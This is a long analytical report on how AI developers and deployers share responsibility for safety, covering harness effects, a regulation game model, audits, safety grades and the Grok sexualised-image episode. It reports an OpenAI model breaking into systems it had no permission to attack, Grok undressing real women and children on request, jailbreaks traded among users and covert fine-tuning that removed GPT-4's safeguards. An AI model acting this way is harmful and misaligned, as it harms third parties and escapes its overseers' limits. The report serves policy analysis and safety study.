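Instructions and tools can still make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model compromises systems it has no permission to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production instructions and harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The baseline was the shorter, more general instructions OpenAI uses to test research models.

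OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and "can drop" does not mean the reduction always happens. The company gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it. Its technical report also attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The finding is good evidence that the setup matters a great deal, but it does not support a general claim that production safeguards make models 100 times safer.

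This result also complicates the argument about control. OpenAI wrote the instructions and the harness, so it controlled both halves of the result, but the model's parameters alone did not determine how dangerous the model was. A deployer that connects the same model to its own tools, with only a brief general instruction, may get much less protection than a ChatGPT user. The deployer could also add protection that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

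Developers can pass some of these measures on to customers. OpenAI recommends that Codex users turn on "auto-review", which has a second model check any action that requires special permission. The reviewer can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on runs from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A small company could use such a tool without building it, but would still have to turn it on.

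### Why a developer might leave safety to its customers

A developer that can improve safety may still have a financial reason to let somebody else pay for it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this as a game between a developer, G, and a deployer, D. The developer moves first and raises the product's safety from zero to β₀. The deployer can then raise it further, to β₁. The two companies share the revenue, which increases with the final level of safety. Their profits are:

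U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1−δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁−β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and δ is the developer's share. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the formulas square the amount of work, each improvement costs more than the one before.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally (δ = ½), with r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1. The formulas become:

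U_G = β₁ − β₀²

U_D = β₁ − (β₁−β₀)²

The deployer gains *x* by adding *x* units of safety and pays *x*² for them, so it makes the most money by adding 0.5. The developer can predict this, so it faces the same calculation and also adds 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.8. The product is already at 1.0, but the requirement lowers its final safety to 0.8, because the developer can now invest nothing and rely on the law to make the deployer do the work. The deployer has to raise safety from zero to 0.8 at a cost of 0.64, which leaves it a profit of 0.16. It stays because leaving the market would earn it nothing. The developer earns 0.80 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it earned before.

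The regulator can prevent this by also requiring the developer to reach 0.5. The deployer then adds its usual 0.5, and final safety returns to 1.0. The formulas give these results for different rules:

| Minimum safety required | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
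| Developer 0.5, deployer 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Developer 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Deployer 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer 0.6, deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, a safety minimum for the deployer alone reduces safety only if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. A minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. A minimum above 1.0 improves safety, but the developer can invest just enough to keep the deployer in business and take almost all the profit.

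The last row is the most attractive because the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without rules. The companies could not easily reach this result by agreement. If the developer raised its level to 0.6 and the deployer had no legal minimum, the deployer would stop at 1.1, and the developer would earn 0.74, slightly less than if it had not raised its level. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it lets each company count on the other to do its part. They suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

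Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule for the deployer alone can backfire and reduce safety in every game with these cost and revenue formulas, as long as both companies receive some revenue. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. The researchers also find the effect in simulations where the companies can invest in performance as well as safety.

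The model is theoretical, uses no data from real companies, and makes strong assumptions. It treats safety as a single number and assumes that revenue rises steadily with it. In practice, customers often can't tell how safe a product is. If they don't pay more for a safer one, neither company in the model has any reason to invest in safety without regulation. Harm to bystanders, such as the classmate whose photograph somebody uploads, influences the companies' decisions in the model only if it affects revenue.

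The model also assumes that each company knows the other's costs and tries only to maximise its profit, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules. It includes no rival developer that a dissatisfied deployer could switch to, though such competition might stop a developer from investing nothing. The example above fixes the revenue split, but in the full model the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rules. The deployer can add safety but never remove it, and a unit of its work is worth as much as a unit of the developer's, although a filter added by the homework company may be no substitute for better training.

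Despite these limits, the model gives a plausible reason to worry about regulating only the final product. It is a stronger argument for minimum standards for both companies than for making the developer responsible for everything.

### Context, modification and unequal harm

The main objection to relying on developers is that they often know too little about how people will use their models. A request for help with a farewell letter could come from someone changing jobs, a novelist, or a person considering suicide. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but would still help with creative writing about it when details suggested the story was about the user. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a model may now urge someone to seek support and supply the troubling material in the same response.

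A model that refused every such request would fail the novelist. The company that runs a fiction-writing app or a counselling service knows more about why people use it, and can set stricter or looser rules.

Developers can use some context too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry important warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In difficult internal tests across several conversations, the share of safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the figure doesn't show how often the model still failed. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but an error could still carry over into a later conversation.

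Deployers can also remove protection. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service for customising models to secretly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. They also cite research on techniques for making a finished model more capable. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer's safety assessment may therefore describe a weaker and better-behaved model than the one a deployer offers.

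Such changes are possible, but Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of them causing real harm, perhaps partly because it is hard to prove that a modification, rather than the original model, was responsible. The developer also keeps some influence, at least over a closed model, because it decides which modifications to allow and can test the results.

People also disagree about what a safe answer is. Developers ask clinicians to rate chatbots' responses to mental health questions, but Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that experts rarely agree on what counts as safe. In OpenAI's own reviews, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people who each approved half of the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians did much better than chance but still disagreed about roughly one response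 in four.

If a developer trains its model to follow a single score, it settles these disputes in the same way for a billion people. Stanford University (2026) explains that the study's researchers want developers to adapt safety frameworks to individuals and learn from experts' disagreements. This is a good argument against one detailed standard for every use, but a weaker one against a common minimum, because a novelist, a psychiatrist and a homework company can all agree that a chatbot should not encourage a suicidal person to die.

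Even a standard that everyone accepts can protect people unequally. Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 5.5% of the time for the rest, perhaps because they write in a language with less training data. The average is 1%:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%

An update then reduces the majority's failure rate to 0.3% but raises the minority's to 6.3%. The average falls to 0.9%, so the developer could announce a 10% improvement even though the people at greatest risk are worse off. A company whose customers all belong to the minority would face a 6.3% failure rate, regardless of the published average.

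A failure rate calculated across all of ChatGPT's users could hide serious problems among teenagers. OpenAI built a separate version of ChatGPT for them, but Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, called it an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) also found that safeguards meant to alert parents when a teenager might be suicidal had failed to do so.

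These objections weaken the claim that developers alone determine how much harm people suffer, but much of the claim about the baseline still holds. Williams and colleagues take a similar position on regulation, expecting that governments will have to make the original developers reduce the risks from later modifications. They would regulate the companies that modify models only if those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level and extra rules would meaningfully reduce it.

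For the homework app, a sensible division would make OpenAI responsible for a model that tends to break into forbidden systems, and the app's maker responsible for giving an agent more access to the school's website than the agent needs. Each company would then handle the part it can change. But the app's maker can do its part only if it knows how the model behaves without ChatGPT's protections and how often it fails for fourteen-year-olds. OpenAI can measure both much more easily, and could publish the results alongside the averages.

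## Staff, time and outside checks: how well the practices are resourced

Risk assessment, red-teaming, incident reporting and patching all need specialists, time and computing power, and outsiders need access to check the results. OpenAI could find out how often its models fail fourteen-year-olds, for example, but it would need people to design the test, run it and read the answers. Developers publish only scattered figures on what they spend, so outside groups that grade them provide much of the evidence.

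### What the work consumes

Some tests need experts who are hard to find. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers with those of 19 people with PhDs on one set of laboratory questions and 12 on another. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with weapons. These figures come from the evidence behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

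The computing cost of safeguards varies widely. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing bill, while Anthropic's latest weapons filters add about 1% to the cost of running a model.

Companies mostly don't disclose staff numbers. The institute asked nine companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people were in them. OpenAI also hasn't published how many alarms human reviewers read, so their workload is hard to judge.

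Outside testers are short of people too. OpenAI told the institute that METR had decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was giving priority to a longer project with OpenAI. A developer that is willing to work with outside testers may therefore find none available.

### Testing time and safety teams

Testing lasted six or seven months before release in two of the early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. Only two companies told the Future of Life Institute how long an outside evaluator had continuous access to their latest model. Both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, "more than three". Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days.

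These figures are not directly comparable, because six months covers a whole exercise and two weeks covers one evaluator's access. But testers have also complained about having too little time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days where they had once had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation saves time on known risks but helps less with unexpected ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work.

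The timing of outside tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its latest model only after many of its own staff had begun using it. Internal use can lead to harm outside the company, as in July 2026, when a break-in at Hugging Face began with models running inside OpenAI.

OpenAI is also the best-known example of a company breaking up a safety team. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Without staff numbers, outsiders can't tell whether more or fewer people at the company now work on safety.

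### Two companies that slowed down

Developers can also make time by delaying their own work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company used the time to isolate its test environments and networks and introduce continuous security testing. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it ten days later.

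On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, though no accident had preceded the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to one in September that called for a slowdown. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the reasons for the delay, which were to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment. One reader commented that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

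Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

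Both views can be right, because six weeks may be enough to secure a data centre yet barely affect when the world gets more dangerous models. For users of Anthropic's next model, the security and alignment work matters more than the effect on the AI race.

### The Summer 2026 safety index

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, and five companies also answered a survey.

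Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Score | Risk assessment |
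|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

In risk assessment, the reviewers credited the top three with documented tests, outside testers and bug bounties. They found little to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. xAI had done some testing, but one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in it, including a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests.

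xAI fell furthest, from fourth place to seventh. It did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Reviewers also failed it on current harms, partly over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing more detail on how it identifies risks.

Small differences in the letter grades mean little. The lowest passing grade starts at 0.7, and a grade one step higher in a single area would have brought xAI to that score or within a rounding error of it. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+, though the institute calls it a C+ in its text. The institute also added two indicators to this edition, on major incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall without its practices getting worse. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is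 far too large to be explained by these effects.

### Scoring the written frameworks

Stelling and colleagues looked only at what companies had promised in writing. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

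The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can adopt practices from older industries. Many had not. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk.

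A score of this kind can show what a company has committed to and whether it has weakened a promise, but not whether it keeps its promises or does good work it never wrote down. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The Future of Life Institute also looked at practice, but it had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it often could not tell poor safety work from poor disclosure.

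The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. A few months later, Anthropic delayed its training on its own despite the weaker promise. The written promise still matters, because a customer would be unwise to count on the company doing the same next time.

The result also depends on how the frameworks are graded. The institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling's study, but its own reviewers did the grading. They gave Anthropic's framework a B−, which sounds much better than 34%.

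### Outside auditors: access, independence and money

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using information the public can't see, including training records, the model's inner workings and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, they see more for themselves and assess the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

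Most outside testing before release still involves sending requests to a model. OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had given some testers a version trained not to refuse. Google DeepMind said it had switched off the filters relevant to each tester's work. None of the three reported letting testers retrain the model or examine its internal calculations. Testers can learn a lot about what a model does from its responses, but not whether the company ignored a warning.

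Payment creates another difficulty, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government testers. It did not say the same of Apollo Research, SecureBio or the security company Irregular. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. Readers should know who paid for a test, though payment doesn't make the findings wrong. Apollo, for example, cautioned against relying on its own encouraging results for Astra.

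Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also want governments to set up a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects American accounting firms. They consider it urgent to find other ways to pay auditors.

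Companies often control what testers can publish. OpenAI must approve findings from pre-launch testing before testers release them, but testers can freely publish tests of the released model. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators began working inside the company and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

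METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic let METR disclose this and describe what was missing. METR also said that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

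An audit can also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model's published summary. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the facts they depend on change.

### The White House accord and California's proposals

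On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers: controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

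The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed on dates, set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
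| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

An external auditor could matter most at xAI, given the doubts about whether it has a real safety team. But the companies have only four weeks to hire their auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House asks for an auditor "to monitor model safety". That description could fit either METR's six evaluators or a consultant who reads documents chosen by the company.

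California is moving towards legal requirements for outside checks. A law on independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety, passed in September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Another, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November, a state report recommended going further. Under its proposals, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

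These are recommendations, and much depends on details such as who pays the auditors. Some developers want rules like these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators. A company that already pays for these has an interest in making its rivals pay too, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one. A voluntary accord would not legally prevent a company from dropping its auditor when money is tight.

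### What smaller developers can afford

Many costs of safety work are no lower for smaller companies. If a year of specialist testing and auditing cost $2 million, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $20 million. If California applied the same detailed requirements to both, the smaller one might have to close or stop training models.

Lack of money explains only some of the poor grades. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies but got an F for risk assessment. xAI trains some of the world's largest models but failed overall. Publishing a safety framework or a way to report problems costs little, yet DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a framework.

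Shared tools make the technical work much cheaper. A small developer can test its model with public collections of attacks, or study the conversations Transluce has published. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering training data can also be cheap. Government testers can help too, as they did with Kimi K3.

Public tests cover only known failures, and a developer can train its model to pass them without making it safer in other ways. Somebody also has to understand the results, fix the model and answer complaints, such as one from a woman whose picture is circulating at work. A company with two engineers may have nobody to spare for this.

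Open-weight developers save money on monitoring, but they can't recall a faulty model, so they have reason to spend more on testing before release. Brundage and colleagues would include many of them in their auditing scheme, which covers general-purpose models up to a year behind the leading ones. They recommend the lowest level of assurance for every developer the scheme covers and, for now, the second level only for those closest to the frontier.

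Requirements would fit the risk better if they depended on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company. A small firm that adapts an existing model to help with homework could rely mainly on shared tests and a working complaints address. A firm about to publish a model that can break into company networks needs expert testing first, however few people it employs. If it can't pay for that, a government institute could do the testing, or the firm could keep the model behind an API until someone has tested it.

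## People harmed when safeguards are weak: Grok's images and long ChatGPT conversations

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, closely resembles the hypothetical photo editor. In December 2025 Grok began editing photographs for everyone on X, Musk's social network, and users had it remove the clothes of women and children in photographs. It posted the results publicly, where researchers could count them. Any harm ChatGPT has done to people in distress is much harder to measure, because it happened in private conversations and the best-known accounts come from people who are suing OpenAI.

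### How the editor reached everyone on X

Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making pictures and videos, was at first part of a separate app. On 15 August 2025, a coalition of fifteen groups asked officials to investigate it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) quotes an xAI employee saying the tool could "do nudity", though the app had some obstacles to using real photographs.

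In December xAI opened image editing to all users of X, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users could reply to a stranger's picture with a short request, and Grok's account would publicly post the altered version. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces a surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

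### How many images, and how certain the numbers are

Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in images from the first week of January and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample from 11 days of images, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) looked at what people in the images were wearing.

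| Study | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of children | 0.5% | 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's three million, which could be off by about 30,000 either way at the 95% confidence level. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images:

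101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The figure of 23,000 images is a central estimate, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, although Vergnolle (2026) describes it as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Some of those images may fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, which varies between countries.

Differences in what the groups counted matter more than sampling error. CCDH included men and children, and counted people in swimwear. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so women in minimal clothing made up about 43% of the images. That is close to Conger and colleagues' 41%, which suggests the two larger estimates differ mainly because of their definitions.

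None of these studies counted victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH did not check whether people had agreed to the edits. Some users may have been editing pictures of themselves or of invented people. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin looked at users' requests, and the Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 500 posts in that study sought non-consensual images of real women or minors. That sample is too small and too different from the others to estimate how many victims the three million images involve, and one woman may appear in dozens of them.

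The broad conclusion holds despite these doubts. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real person who had not consented, Grok would still have made 180,000 such images in nine days. The hypothetical photo company would have refused to launch if it expected more than ten such images a week.

### Two weeks of partial restrictions

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make the same kinds of images as before. On 14 January X said that nobody could use the account any longer to put real people into bikinis or similar clothes. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal.

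Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely stopped producing bikini pictures, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the app was reportedly still undressing real people in images after 14 January.

Reuters journalists tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and in 29 of 43 (67%) later that month, a fall that could easily be due to chance. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Grok did this even when users said that the people pictured had not consented. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or very similar requests.

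Later evidence is less systematic. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation still found explicit images on the platform in June. An old image can stay online after the tool that made it has improved, so this finding is better evidence about removal than about the editor. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November.

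X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). X's safety team said in November that people had deliberately got around the safeguards.

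That explanation fits the users who traded jailbreaks, but many others didn't have to evade a safeguard, because Grok complied when they simply asked it to remove somebody's clothes.

### Which step would have caught it

A risk assessment should have listed this hazard. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. Her evidence about the published reports is strong, but the reports cannot show what xAI's engineers discussed privately.

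Red-teamers would have needed little skill to find the failure, because ordinary requests triggered it. The rival chatbots' refusals also suggest that a fix was technically possible. But xAI may have had almost nobody to do this work. Vergnolle cites a newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave the company a failing grade on current harms.

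Monitoring could have limited the damage even without testing. Between 31 December and 8 January, Grok posted almost 500,000 images a day. The two estimated shares imply roughly 200,000 to 320,000 sexualised images for each day the feature stayed on. X took eight days to restrict the feature to paying users and another six to ban the bikini edits. A company can usually disable a feature within hours, and a trial with 1% of users might have revealed the problem before most people had access.

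These arguments assume xAI wanted to prevent the images. Virginia alleges that it didn't, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" that helped attract users. The state cites Grok's published system instructions, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean underage. No court has ruled on this allegation. If Virginia is right, more red-teaming would have achieved little, because testers would have reported a risk the company had already chosen to take.

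### Where regulators and courts stand

Regulators have been slower than the company. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. As of the 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had made no findings and had narrowed the case to illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case does not cover xAI, because British law limits Ofcom's power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Grok's app and website, which X's January restrictions left open, therefore also fall largely outside the case.

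The EU started its own investigation two weeks after Ofcom did. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said it would examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the EU doesn't enforce the ones it already has.

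In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws on 23 November, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate protection was unlawful, which would make the companies liable even if they had been honest about the safeguards. Oregon's law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia's up to $2,500, so the totals will depend heavily on what the courts count as one violation.

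xAI has already lost one argument over regulation. Minnesota banned services that let users make non-consensual sexual images from 1 August, with fines of $500,000, and TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports that the company tried and failed to stop the law. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, a case that Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, describes as a test of an AI company's liability for what its system produces.

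### The people who did the work instead

The women in the pictures were often the first to discover that the safeguards had failed. "Immediately delete this," one of them wrote to Grok on 5 January. She had to notice the image, work out where it had come from and ask for its removal while other people were looking at it. Removal was slow even for the worst material. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

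People who go to court can face further difficulties. Women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes had to fight to stay anonymous when the company tried to learn their names. The judge found their fears of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In a class action described in SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), a minor alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph taken when she was 11, and that he shared them online. The plaintiffs report severe distress, humiliation and continuing anxiety. They are also suing Stability AI, which they accuse of releasing an early open-weight image model without adequate safeguards.

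Public bodies took on work that xAI should have done before launch. Ofcom's staff red-teamed Grok at the regulator's expense in February and March, after the harm had occurred, using their own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The city of Baltimore sued in March, and its *Complaint* (2026) asks for penalties and an order to change the companies' conduct. A group of American attorneys general demanded proof that X's new measures would last.

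Outside researchers could have helped, but Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the organisation's work on AI-generated sexual images.

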